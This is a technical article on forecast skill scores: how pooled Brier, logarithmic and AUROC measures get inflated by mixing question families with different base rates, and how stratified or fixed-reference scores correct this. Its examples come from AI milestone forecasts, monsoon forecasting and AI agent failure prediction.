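The Brier score of the in-sample frequency f is f(1 − f). On average f equals p, but f² exceeds p² by the variance of f, which is p(1 − p)/n. The expected score is therefore

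p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n).

A leave-one-out forecast has two sources of error. One is the uncertainty of the outcome itself, p(1 − p), and the other is the error in a frequency estimated from n − 1 questions, p(1 − p)/(n − 1). Because the omitted outcome is independent of the others, the two simply add up:

p(1 − p)(1 + 1/(n − 1)) = p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1).

With n = 5, the expected reference score is 0.8 times p(1 − p) in-sample and 1.25 times p(1 − p) with one question left out. The forecaster who knows the true base rate therefore appears to have a skill of 1 − 1/0.8 = −0.25 in-sample and 1 − 1/1.25 = +0.20 with one question left out. With n = 20, these skills are −0.05 and +0.05. All four are based on ratios of expected scores, so they describe a pool of many such families better than any single family.

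Hamill and Juras describe the in-sample bias and suggest cross-validation, which keeps the data used to set the reference separate from the data being evaluated. Leave-one-out is the simplest form, but in small families it replaces this bias with another of nearly the same size.

The two reference scores contain the same information. In any family of five, the leave-one-out score is (5/4)², or 1.5625, times the in-sample score. Multiplying the in-sample score by n/(n − 1), the usual correction for a sample variance, gives a value between the two scores with expectation p(1 − p). This removes the bias in the reference score for any family with at least two questions. The correction doesn't help when every question in a family resolved the same way, because the in-sample score is then zero and stays zero.

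When a single benchmark score resolves several questions, the evaluator should leave out all the questions about that benchmark together, because the answer to one largely gives away the answers to the others. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, leaving out a whole year at a time when they tested forecasts of the start of India's monsoon rains.

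### Choosing how much to shrink

Shrinkage is most useful for families with extreme results. If none of a family's five questions resolved yes, its in-sample frequency is 0%, but this result is quite likely even when the true rate is 10% or 20%. With μ = 0.31 and m = 4, the shrunken estimate is (0 + 1.24)/9 = 0.14. Estimates for larger families move much less. In the running example, the same formula would raise the base rate of family C, which has 120 questions, only from 5% to 5.8%.

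The best m depends on how much the families really differ. Let the true family base rates have variance τ² around μ, and let σ² be the average of p(1 − p) within families. The expected squared error of the estimate is smallest when

m = σ²/τ².

When families are the same size, this ratio equals (1 − V)/V, with V calculated from the true base rates. An m of 4 is therefore right when about 20% of the outcome variance lies between families. If V were really 0.549, as in the running example, the best m would be about 0.8, and 0 of 5 would give an estimate of 4%. But three families are too few to estimate V well, so choosing m from them would give a false sense of precision.

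Shrinkage can also inflate apparent skill when a family's true base rate is far from the average. For five questions with a true base rate of 5%, leaving one out and shrinking towards 31% with m = 4 gives a forecaster who knows the true rate an apparent skill of about 0.3. That is worse than the 0.20 from leaving one out without shrinkage. If the true rate were 31%, the apparent skill would be only 0.06. An evaluator can reduce this problem by shrinking hard-threshold families towards the average of other hard-threshold families instead of the average of all families.

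Smoothing over a continuous variable is another way to borrow information. In their monsoon study, Aitken and colleagues had 124 years of Indian rain-gauge data, but only one start date per year at each location. They replaced each date with a small bell curve and averaged the curves, so that a week in which the rains had never started could still have a probability above zero. For milestones, an evaluator could let the base rate fall smoothly with distance to the threshold instead of jumping at the boundary between two families.

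### When old frequencies mislead

Taking the reference base rate from independent historical data avoids the small-sample problem only if the rate stays the same. If the historical rate is 5% and the current rate is 50%, a reference forecast of 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 + 0.45² = 0.4525. A forecaster who knows only the current rate and always forecasts 50% scores 0.25, which gives an apparent skill of about 0.45.

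Base rates can change a lot in AI. According to a September 2026 report by QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in between, leaving 43 of the original 50 problems, but the corrections probably explain only a small part of the rise. Four months before GPT-6 Astra's result, traders on Manifold thought a score of 90% very unlikely. Anyone who had used difficult mathematics benchmarks in 2025 to estimate the base rate for questions about reaching 90% would have found almost no successes.

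Seasonal temperature forecasting has a slower version of this problem. *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (Barnston, Li and colleagues) evaluates forecasts that the International Research Institute for Climate and Society issued from 1997 to 2008. The forecasters gave probabilities for below-normal, near-normal and above-normal temperatures. The boundaries between categories came from a past 30-year period in which each category was equally common, and the reference probability was one-third for each.

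Because the climate had warmed since the 30-year period, above-normal temperatures were more common than the reference implied. Barnston and colleagues point out that forecasters could raise their skill scores by always leaning towards warmth, even if they could not tell a warmer year from a cooler one. Doing so did not improve their results on a measure based only on ranking. In Africa in late northern summer, for example, the skill score looked better than the ranking measure, which was below the 50% expected by chance.

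In a simple yes/no version, if above-normal temperatures now occur half the time but the reference probability is still one-third, a constant forecast of 50% has a skill of 0.10. The IRI forecasters earned this kind of credit even though they gave above-normal temperatures too low a probability.

### Building a trend reference

A trend reference extends recent progress to the deadline and turns the result into a probability. Let x be the current best score, g the monthly improvement, h the number of months left, T the threshold, and d the standard deviation of the error in the projected score. If the errors are roughly normal,

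P(yes) = Φ((x + gh − T)/d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the best score is 40% and rising 4 points a month, and the question is whether it will reach 60% in six months. The projected score is 40 + 4 × 6 = 64%. If the projection error has a standard deviation of 8 points, the threshold is half a standard deviation below the projection, and the probability of reaching it is Φ(0.5) = 0.69. A persistence forecast gives a probability of 0 because it assumes the score stays at 40%.

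The probability is sensitive to the slope of the estimated trend. It is 0.40 at 3 points a month and 0.89 at 5, so the standard deviation should include uncertainty about the slope. If the slope might be off by 1 point a month, that adds an independent error of 6 points after six months. Combining this with the original 8 points gives a standard deviation of 10 and lowers the probability to 0.66. A practical way to set the standard deviation is to apply the same rule to older benchmarks and measure how far its six-month projections missed.

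A straight line also fails near the top of the scale, where a score of 90% rising 4 points a month would reach 114% in six months. Fitting the trend to the log odds of the score, ln(x/(1 − x)), keeps the projection below 100%. For the example that starts at 40%, the log-odds version also projects about 64%, so the two methods differ little in the middle of the scale.

Unlike an in-sample frequency, a trend reference can give each question its own probability without copying the outcomes. This works only if the evaluator estimates the slope and the error from data available on the forecast date. A slope fitted to FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026 would average 6.6 points a month, but nobody could have calculated it when the tier launched in July 2025. For a new benchmark, the evaluator has to use a slope from similar benchmarks or fall back on a family base rate.

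A trend reference can be badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match how often the events happen. If it gives 70% to a group of questions and only half resolve yes, a forecaster can get a skill of 0.14 by stating 50% for all of them. In their proposed standards, Aitken and colleagues call for checking the calibration of the reference as well as the forecast. They consider poor calibration a sign that a climatology is either unsuitable or based on too few cases.

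### Updating the reference as the deadline approaches

Forecasters often update their answers while a question is open, so the reference needs to account for the date. The monsoon study by Aitken and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Farmers in India can see whether continuous rains have started, but a static climatology doesn't use this information and keeps assigning probability to dates that have already passed.

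In a region around 18°N, the static climatology gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after June 26. If they have not started by then, the correct calculation divides that 9% by the probability remaining for all dates after June 26. This raises the chance to 42%, which implies that the remaining probability was about 21%. The team calls the updated version an "evolving-expectations" model and argues that forecasts are worth sending to farmers only if they beat it.

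For forecasts one week ahead, their system combining AI weather models with historical data improved the Brier score by about 25% over the static climatology but only about 15% over the updated one. On their own, the AI weather models did not meet the team's standard for forecasts more than a week ahead.

The probability of reaching a milestone by its deadline usually falls as we wait, because less time remains and the milestone may never be reached. The monsoon differs because it arrives every year, so a delay makes an imminent start more likely. If a milestone has a constant 3% chance each month, the probability falls from 31% with a year left to 17% with six months left and 3% with one month left. If the reference stays at 31%, a forecaster who states 3% in the final month has an apparent skill of 0.73 just from accounting for the time left.

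Even a sensible reference is harder to beat in some years than in others. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, found that climatology's ranked probability score (an extension of the Brier score to ordered categories) was about 0.5 for monsoon forecasts in 2019–2024 and 0.75 in 2004–2021. A system that scored 0.45 in both periods would have a skill of 0.10 in the first and 0.40 in the second. The combined monsoon system was about as accurate in 2025 as in a typical year, but its skill was high because the rains stalled for over two weeks and climatology scored badly.

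A year of suddenly faster AI progress could inflate forecasters' skill scores in the same way. Publishing the reference's Brier score beside the skill score lets readers see whether a high skill score came from good forecasts or a poor reference.

Under the proposed weather standards, the reference may also need to include the best forecast already freely available to users. For AI milestones, that could be a prediction-market price. Scoring forecasters against such a reference shows what they add to public opinion, which is a much harder test than improving on a base rate.

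### What published skill scores compare against

Hamill and Juras ask authors to describe exactly how they calculate a score, because small changes in method can alter it dramatically. The name "Brier skill score" doesn't specify the reference forecast. Some evaluators use a constant 50%, while the evaluation of GenCast, a weather model, used a single rate from the evaluation set for all locations. Masiwal and colleagues instead compared GenCast's forecasts of monsoon dates with the historical average for each grid cell, so the same model has been compared with both a pooled and a local reference.

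Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, use the name for a score without a reference forecast at all. Their benchmark replays three months of news and has AI agents answer open-ended questions about coming events. An agent can list up to five possible answers with probabilities. The score on each question is

1 − Σ (p(o) − y(o))²,

where p(o) is the probability given to answer o, y(o) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and the sum includes the correct answer even if the agent did not list it. A fully confident correct answer scores 1, a fully confident wrong answer scores −1, and an agent that gives no probability to anything scores 0.

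An agent that abstains therefore scores zero, and one with modest knowledge and calibrated probabilities can score higher. If an agent offers one answer with a chance a of being right and states a probability p, its expected score is 2ap − p². The best choice is p = a, which gives a². The top agent in the benchmark was right on 25% of questions. At that accuracy, an agent would score about 0.06 if it always stated 25%, but below zero if it always stated more than 50%. Several open-weight models did score below zero, which suggests overconfidence but doesn't show how they would have compared with a base rate.

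When a forecast gives probabilities for both answers to a yes/no question, the FutureSim formula becomes 1 minus twice the Brier score. A constant 50% forecast then scores 0.5, and a constant 5% forecast scores 0.905 in a family with a 5% base rate.

Applied to the 200 questions in the running example, the three definitions give these results:

| Zero point of the score | Always 31% | Family base rates only | The example's forecaster |
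|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant 50% | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Abstention, as in FutureSim | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| One rate for the evaluation set | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The example's forecaster scores between 0.58 and 0.82 for the same answers, depending on which of the three definitions is used. Under each definition, someone who knew only the three family base rates would score within 0.03 of that forecaster.

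## Computing a skill score that removes the inflation

On the running example's 200 questions, someone who knew only the three family base rates would score almost as high as the forecaster under any of those three definitions. An evaluator can remove the credit for knowing the base rates by comparing each forecast with the base rate of its own family. The two main ways to combine these comparisons can lead to different conclusions about whether a forecaster has any skill.

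### The stratified skill score

The stratified skill score is an ordinary Brier skill score with a better reference. The procedure has four steps:

1. Assign every question to a family and set the family's base rate.
2. Calculate the forecaster's average Brier score over all questions.
3. Calculate the average Brier score of a reference that states the family's base rate on each question.
4. Divide the first average by the second and subtract the result from 1.

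In the running example, the two averages are 0.09 and 0.0965, so the stratified skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.0965 = 0.07. The same forecasts had a pooled skill score of 0.58 and a score of 0.64 against a constant forecast of 50%.

A score of 0.07 might suggest that the forecaster was slightly better than the base rate in most families. In fact, the forecaster beat it only in family B. The stratified score is a weighted average of the skill scores in the separate families, and the weight of family k is proportional to

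nₖpₖ(1 − pₖ),

where nₖ is its number of questions. This is the family's contribution to the reference's total error. It comes to 3.6 for A, 10 for B and 5.7 for C, which gives B 52% of the weight.

### Averaged family skill

The second procedure calculates a skill score in each family first and averages afterwards. The forecaster's family skills are 1 − 0.10/0.09 = −0.11 in A, 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.20 in B and 1 − 0.05/0.0475 = −0.05 in C. The evaluator then chooses the weights:

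| Score | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stratified skill score | 18.7% | 51.8% | 29.5% | 0.07 |
| Averaged family skill, weighted by questions | 20% | 20% | 60% | −0.01 |
| Averaged family skill, equal weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.01 |

All three results use the same skill scores for each family and differ only in how much B counts. Weighting by number of questions makes sense if the mix of questions reflects what the evaluator cares about. Equal weights are better if family C has 120 questions only because hard thresholds were easy to write.

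Hamill and Juras, who proposed both corrections, note that averaging may fit forecasters' intuition better. If two locations with equal samples have skills of 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, but the stratified score depends on which location had the perfect forecasts. With base rates of 50% and 5%, the stratified score would be 0.84 if the location with the 50% base rate had them and 0.16 if the other did.

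### Correcting a published pooled score

Readers can often convert a published pooled skill score into a stratified one without seeing any forecasts. The Brier score of the pooled reference is p(1 − p), and the Brier score of the family base rates is smaller by the factor 1 − V, where V is the between-family share. If the stratified skill score is S, the forecaster's Brier score must therefore be (1 − S)(1 − V)p(1 − p). Dividing by p(1 − p) and subtracting from 1 gives

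pooled skill = 1 − (1 − S)(1 − V) = V + (1 − V)S.

Solving for S gives the correction:

S = (pooled skill − V)/(1 − V).

In the running example, V is 0.549 and the pooled skill is 0.579, so S = 0.030/0.451 = 0.07. Besides the pooled skill, the reader needs only the number of questions and yes outcomes in each family to compute S. Averaged family skill also requires the forecaster's Brier score in each family.

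The correction magnifies errors in the published figures. If the pooled score is reported as 0.58, its unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.585, which puts the stratified score anywhere from 0.06 to 0.08. Errors in V matter more. If a reader guessed the family base rates, a resulting V of 0.50 would give a stratified score of 0.16, while a V of 0.60 would give −0.05. When V is large, the correction therefore requires an accurate record of how each family resolved.

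The identity also assumes that both references use frequencies from the questions being evaluated. If the published score uses a different reference, the reader can recover the forecaster's Brier score and compare it directly with the Brier score of the family base rates. For example, a constant 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, so a skill of 0.64 against it means the forecaster's Brier score is 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09.

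A positive pooled score is very easy to achieve when V is large. Setting the pooled skill to zero gives S = −V/(1 − V), which is −1.22 in the example, so a forecaster could have more than twice the squared error of the family base rates and still get a positive pooled score.

The factor 1 − V also shows how much pooling shrinks the differences between forecasters. Suppose a second forecaster answers the same 200 questions with a Brier score of 0.08. The two stratified scores are 0.07 and 0.17, but the pooled scores are 0.58 and 0.63. Pooling shrinks the gap from 0.104 to 0.047, a factor of 0.451. Hamill and Juras warn that this makes it harder to judge whether one forecasting model is better than another. But the sampling error of the difference shrinks by the same factor, so the main danger is that readers will dismiss a real difference as too small to matter.

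### Measuring skill in bits

The logarithmic score allows a simpler correction. For each question, the evaluator takes

log₂(forecaster's probability for the outcome / reference's probability for the outcome)

and averages the results. The unit is the bit. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome twice the probability that the reference gave it gains one bit on that question, and a forecaster who gave it half the probability loses one.

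We can't calculate this from the Brier scores in the running example alone, but the following forecasts would produce exactly those scores. The forecaster states 80% on every question in family A and 10% on every question in family C. In family B, the forecaster states 70% on 21 questions, of which 15 resolve yes, and 30% on the other 19, of which 5 resolve yes.

These forecasts gain 0.432 bits per question over the overall base rate of 31%. The family base rates alone gain 0.428 bits, so the forecaster adds only about 0.005 bits. That figure combines a gain of 0.149 bits per question in family B with losses of 0.053 in A and 0.024 in C.

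The correction is a subtraction because a forecaster's gain over the overall rate always equals the forecaster's gain over the family rate plus the family rate's gain over the overall rate. It subtracts the same 0.428 bits from the gain of every forecaster who answered the same questions, so pooling does not shrink the differences between them. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* also uses a difference for the logarithmic score, although it uses a ratio for the Brier score. The expected logarithmic score is the outcome's uncertainty plus a penalty for stating the wrong probability. When two forecasts concern the same events, subtracting one score from the other cancels the uncertainty and leaves only the difference in penalties.

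Another reason Wheatcroft prefers differences is that readers can convert them back into probabilities. A gain of 0.432 bits means that the forecaster's probabilities for the actual outcomes were about 35% higher, as a geometric average, than those from the overall base rate. Against the family base rates, the improvement is about 0.3%. Expressing the gain as a share of the greatest possible gain would hide these figures. Unlike a ratio, an average difference is also unbiased in small samples if the evaluator fixes the reference beforehand.

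*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends that evaluators always include the logarithmic score because of this direct interpretation. Its other main argument is that the logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This property matters for forecasts with many possible outcomes but not for yes/no questions, where the probability of one answer determines the probability of the other.

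If a family of five questions has one yes, the leave-one-out base rate for the yes question is 0%, and any forecaster who gave it a positive probability has an infinite gain. Shrinking the base rate prevents this. A mistaken resolution can also cause a large loss. If a forecaster states 0.1% on a family C question and someone wrongly resolves it as yes, the forecaster loses 5.6 bits relative to the 5% base rate. Averaged over 200 questions, that is 0.028 bits each, several times the forecaster's whole corrected gain. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated method of resolving questions. They also show that, when some resolutions are wrong, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic score by keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1 than by stating the true probability.

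### Giving every family the same base rate

An evaluator who is still writing the questions can instead choose events that all have the same base rate, such as an island's temperature exceeding its own median. The pooled and stratified scores are then equal.

For milestones, the evaluator can use a trend reference to set the thresholds. The earlier benchmark has a six-month projection of 64% with a standard deviation of 8 points, so it has a 25% chance of exceeding about 69%. Suppose a slower benchmark starts at 20% and rises 1 point a month, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Its six-month projection is 26%, and it has a 25% chance of exceeding about 29%. Questions about 69% on the first benchmark and 29% on the second can go in the same family because the trend reference gives both about the same chance.

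Even if the trend is wrong and faster progress makes 60% of these questions resolve yes instead of 25%, V stays small as long as the yes rate rises by about the same amount in each family.

The drawback is that the questions now cover only whether progress will beat the trend. A benchmark score could rise from 40% to 90% over a few years while staying on trend, and a forecaster who foresaw this would get no credit. The method also can't correct old yes/no forecasts, because the probability of a score reaching 69% can't be inferred from the probability of it reaching 90%. It can work with old forecasts that cover the whole range of scores, such as Manifold's prices for bands of FrontierMath scores.

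Weather forecasts show how the choice of event affects the reference. One event in *GenCast* is a surface temperature above the 99.9th percentile of climatology. If the percentile comes from each location's own record, the base rate is about 0.1% everywhere, so the paper's single reference probability does little harm. It does more harm in the paper's cyclone example, where the base rate varies by location.

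An alternative is to reweight the resolved cases. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) weights cases by outcome and clinical context while keeping the overall prevalence unchanged, and uses that prevalence as the reference forecast. An evaluator of milestone forecasts could choose weights that give every family a base rate of 31%. In family A, each yes would then count as 0.34 of a question and each no as 6.9 questions.

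Reweighting would treat honest forecasters unfairly. Someone who correctly stated 90% throughout family A would appear badly overconfident because only 31% of that family's weighted outcomes are yes. In the running example, a forecaster who stated the three family base rates would have a skill of −0.55 after reweighting. The skill of such a forecaster is always −V, so reweighting turns the undeserved credit into an equal penalty. To avoid this, the evaluator would also have to adjust each forecast to the new base rate, for instance by dividing the forecast odds in family A by about 20.

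### When few questions resolve yes

Family skill becomes unstable when yes outcomes are rare. Suppose the forecaster still states 10% on all 120 questions in family C, but fewer than six of them resolve yes:

| Yes outcomes in C | Skill in C | Averaged family skill, weighted by questions | Stratified skill score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| 3 | −0.23 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1 | −1.02 | −0.59 | 0.04 |
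| 0 | undefined | undefined | 0.03 |

The forecasts are the same in every row. The skill in C falls because the Brier score of the family's observed frequency approaches zero, so a small absolute error becomes a large relative one. The stratified score hardly changes because the other two families keep its denominator from getting too small.

Hamill and Juras acknowledge that outliers may distort a weighted average of subset skills. Outliers pull the average down, since a skill score cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. A forecaster who is excellent in nine families can therefore have a negative average because of a tiny error in the tenth.

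### Rewarding honest forecasts

The incentive to misreport that comes from dividing by the reference's score is strongest when the evaluator calculates a skill score for each question and averages them. A forecaster who believes the probability of yes is b, and faces a reference of r, then gets the best expected score by stating

q = br² / [br² + (1 − b)(1 − r)²].

If the forecaster believes the probability is 20% and the reference is 5%, reporting 0.07% gives the best expected score. The forecaster thinks the milestone is four times as likely as the reference implies, which is what the evaluator would want to know, but has an incentive to report that it is almost impossible.

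The formula gives q = b for every belief only when r is 50%. This agrees with *Kairosis*, in which Hassoun, Powell and MacKay note that a skill score for a yes/no question is strictly proper only if the reference gets the same score whichever way the question resolves. They advise against using skill scores as rewards in forecasting competitions but consider them useful for comparing methods afterwards.

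Their own results show that question-by-question averages can be hard to interpret even then. They tested ways of combining forecasts on 650 Metaculus questions, using the crowd's median as the reference. Always forecasting 50% had an average skill of −18.7, but a single ratio of the overall Brier scores, 0.250 for the 50% forecast and 0.143 for the median, would have given a skill of −0.75. The difference comes from questions on which the crowd was confident and right. If the median was 98% and the answer was yes, the median's squared error was 0.0004, and the skill of a 50% forecast was −624. One such question lowers the average over 650 questions by almost 1.

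Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit Allan Murphy with showing in 1973 that the Brier skill score, computed as one ratio over all questions, is asymptotically proper. The benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. They reject a later claim that the score is proper in general.

How quickly the incentive disappears depends on the base rate. In a family of 20 independent questions with a reference of 5%, a forecaster who also believes 5% on each question maximises the expected family skill by stating about 0.4%. The reason is the 36% chance that no question resolves yes, in which case the reference's total error is very small and any error by the forecaster counts heavily. With a single ratio over 200 questions like those in the running example, the best answer in family C would be about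 4.8%, which is close to honest.

An evaluator who wants to average over families can remove the incentive entirely by fixing the denominator in advance. If rₖ is a base rate from earlier questions, the skill in family k becomes the average of

[(rₖ − y)² − (q − y)²] / [rₖ(1 − rₖ)],

where q is the forecast and y the outcome. The first squared error does not depend on the forecast, and the denominator is a constant, so the forecaster can improve the expected score only by improving the expected Brier score. This makes the score strictly proper. The reference always scores exactly zero, although a perfect forecaster scores 1 only on average.

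The fixed denominator also removes most of the instability. With an earlier base rate of 5%, the forecaster's skill in family C would still be −0.05 with six yes outcomes, but −0.14 with one and −0.16 with none. If the earlier base rate is wrong, the reference is easier to beat and the weights differ slightly from what the evaluator intended, but forecasters still do best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

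### How much rare events should count

An average Brier score gives rare events little weight, and changing the reference does not fix this. Paleka and colleagues claim that no amount of skill on very rare events can make up for a failure to tell 40% events from 60% events. Their example, with 50 questions at a base rate of 50% and 50 at 5%, supports a weaker conclusion. Compared with forecasting the base rate, perfect forecasts of the 5% questions lower the Brier score by 0.0475 per question, and a skill of just 0.19 on the 50% questions lowers it by the same amount. Suppose one forecaster is perfect on the 5% questions and has no skill on the 50% questions, while another has skill only on the 50% questions. The first gets the better average score only if the second's skill on the 50% questions is below 0.19.

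In this example, the questions with a 5% base rate have 16% of the weight in the stratified skill score. The logarithmic score raises their share of the reference's total loss to 22%, because the uncertainty is 0.29 bits at 5% and 1 bit at 50%.

The difference is larger for rarer events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster's skill score relative to the first is 0.14 using the Brier score and 0.43 using the logarithmic score.

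*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores through the decisions people base on forecasts. Suppose a user takes a precaution whenever the forecast probability exceeds a threshold c. An unnecessary precaution causes a loss of c, and failing to take a necessary one causes a loss of 1 − c. The Brier score is proportional to the user's average loss when all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The logarithmic score instead weights each threshold by 1/[c(1 − c)], which is 21 at 5% and 4 at 50%, so it suits users who would act on a small chance of a serious event.

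Giving more weight to questions that resolved yes is not a safe alternative. *Properization* (2018) shows that weighting a proper score by a function of the outcome makes it improper unless the weight is constant. If each yes counts ten times as much as each no, a forecaster who believes 5% gets the best expected score by stating 34%. Giving more weight to a whole family of questions is safe if the evaluator chooses the weight before the questions resolve, because the same weight then applies to yes and no outcomes.

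Flores and colleagues offer another proper score for users who know roughly how high a probability would lead them to act. It averages losses only over a plausible range of these thresholds. For a range of 5% to 20%, the evaluator treats any forecast below 5% as 5% and any forecast above 20% as 20%. The largest penalty on a question that resolves yes is then seven times the largest penalty on one that resolves no. Forecasts of 20% and 90% get the same score, since the user would act on both.

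### Which score to use

The stratified skill score is the best single replacement for a published pooled score. Readers can often compute it from the published figures, rare outcomes in one family don't overwhelm it, and it gives forecasters little incentive to misreport their probabilities when there are many independent questions. Its main weakness is that it mostly reflects performance on families with uncertain outcomes, so it cannot show that someone forecasts all kinds of milestones well.

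Averaged family skill with a fixed denominator is better for that claim and for a tournament that rewards good forecasts of hard thresholds. It needs base rates from earlier questions. If none exist, the evaluator can use the observed frequencies but should combine families that have only a few yes outcomes.

The gain in bits suits users who care about unlikely milestones with serious consequences, as long as the resolutions are reliable. If they would act only within a known range of probabilities, the restricted Brier score suits them better. Some users can investigate only a limited number of milestones, so acting on one means passing over another. For them, Flores and colleagues recommend ranking measures, such as AUROC when that number is not known in advance.

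Events with equal base rates are most useful in a new tournament about whether progress will be faster or slower than expected. The pooled skill score is appropriate only for measuring how much the forecasts would help someone who couldn't tell the families apart.

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration, because every measure has problems. For milestone questions, these figures are much more useful if evaluators report them separately for each family, along with the number of questions and yes outcomes. Readers who prefer different weights can then recalculate the result.

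## Separating skill between families from skill within them

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen question that resolved yes received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question that resolved no, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUROC suits users who can investigate only a few milestones. It has no reference forecast, so an evaluator can't choose the wrong base rate for it, but pooling families with different base rates still inflates it, as the two-island example showed.

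### Same-family and cross-family pairs

In the running example, 62 questions resolved yes and 138 resolved no, which makes 62 × 138 = 8,556 pairs of one yes and one no. Both questions come from the same family in 1,228 of these pairs (144 in A, 400 in B and 684 in C) and from different families in the other 7,328. The pooled AUROC is a weighted average over the two kinds of pair:

A_pool = w A_within + (1 − w) A_cross,

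where w is the share of pairs that come from the same family, here 1,228/8,556 = 0.14.

If a forecaster gives every question its family's base rate, every same-family pair is a tie, so A_within is exactly 0.5. The forecaster ranks 7,104 of the cross-family pairs correctly, so A_cross is 0.97. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, which looks excellent even though the forecaster can't tell apart any two questions in the same family.

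The example's forecaster did better in family B, stating 70% on about half of the questions and 30% on the rest. The AUROC within that family was 0.725, but this raised the pooled AUROC only from 0.90 to 0.91.

AUROC can hide skill within families even more than the Brier score does. If K families are the same size,

w = (1 − V)/K,

where V is the between-family share of the outcome variance. With 20 equal families and a V of 0.5, half of the variance lies within families, but only 2.5% of the pairs do. Adding more families with similar base rates lowers w further and leaves V about the same.

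A_within weights each family by its number of yes–no pairs, which grows with the square of the family's size. Family C therefore gets 56% of the weight, and the example's forecaster has an A_within of 0.573. Hamill and Juras propose weighting by the number of questions instead, which gives 0.545. Families in which every question resolved the same way have no pairs and drop out of A_within. This will often happen to small families of hard thresholds, since five independent questions with a 5% base rate have only a 23% chance of producing both outcomes.

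### Predicting whether AI agents will succeed

An AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps using software tools, can attempt the same task repeatedly. Researchers can therefore measure directly whether a predictor can tell successful runs of a task from failed ones, or can only tell easy tasks from hard ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that try to predict early in a run whether the agent will fail. The reported AUROCs for published systems of this kind are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

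The data come from public collections of repeated runs. A family here is all runs of one task by one model. The SWE-agent collection has 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models on 3,591 coding tasks, and SWE-rebench has 67,074 runs by one Qwen model on 6,306 coding tasks. LiveClawBench has 6,834 runs by 17 models on 134 tasks in ten domains. In two further sets, two models each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times.

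SWE-rebench and one of the ten-attempt sets each cover a single model, and in both, more than 99.93% of the pairs in the pooled AUROC compare runs of different tasks. The ten-attempt set's families are equal in size, so the formula for w also gives its V, which is about 0.66. About a third of that set's outcome variance therefore lies within tasks, but same-task pairs have less than a thousandth of the weight in its pooled AUROC.

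To show what this allows, the team built a "difficulty oracle", which predicts each run from the failure rate of its task and never sees the run itself. They compared it with predictors that read the first few turns of a run, and with EarlyEval, a published system that can also make a prediction before the agent starts:

| Runs | Predictor | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within task |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-agent | Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
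| SWE-agent | First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| SWE-agent | First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| SWE-agent | First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| SWE-rebench | Difficulty oracle | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| SWE-rebench | First 2 to 20 turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| SWE-rebench | EarlyEval, before the run | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |

Early predictors mostly had a within-task AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55. Prediction was better later in a run and for weaker models. On LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat the link with model strength as an association.

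Another of their experiments resembles a stratified skill score. On LiveClawBench, they predicted failure from the other runs of the same task by the same model, from the current run alone, and from both:

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Brier score | Approximate pooled skill score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task history | 0.894 | 0.103 | 0.58 |
| Current run | 0.726 | 0.211 | 0.13 |
| Both | 0.923 | 0.103 | 0.58 |

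The skill scores in the last column use a reference Brier score of about 0.243, based on the overall failure rate of 58%. The combined predictor's skill is 0.58 against that reference but about zero against task history, so the first figure alone could make watching the run seem very informative. The logarithmic score improved slightly, from 0.350 to 0.340, so the current run did add a little information. Task history was hard to beat even though it consisted of only about two other runs on average.

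A failure rate based on only a few past runs can also be a poor reference. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations with customers instead of coding, the team had about four runs per task and model. The median AUROC was 0.954 when the failure rates included the run under evaluation and 0.855 when they left it out.

### Comparing answers to the same question

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) derives the same decomposition for language models solving math problems. If a dataset has only one attempt per problem, w is zero, so a pooled AUROC, however high, can't show whether a predictor learned anything about the attempt.

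Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, using 192,315 public solutions by the model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Predicting whether each attempt succeeded from the success of other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873. For 92% of the problems, only one other attempt was available. Studies that predict correctness from a model's internal activations report AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, so difficulty could account for scores in that range.

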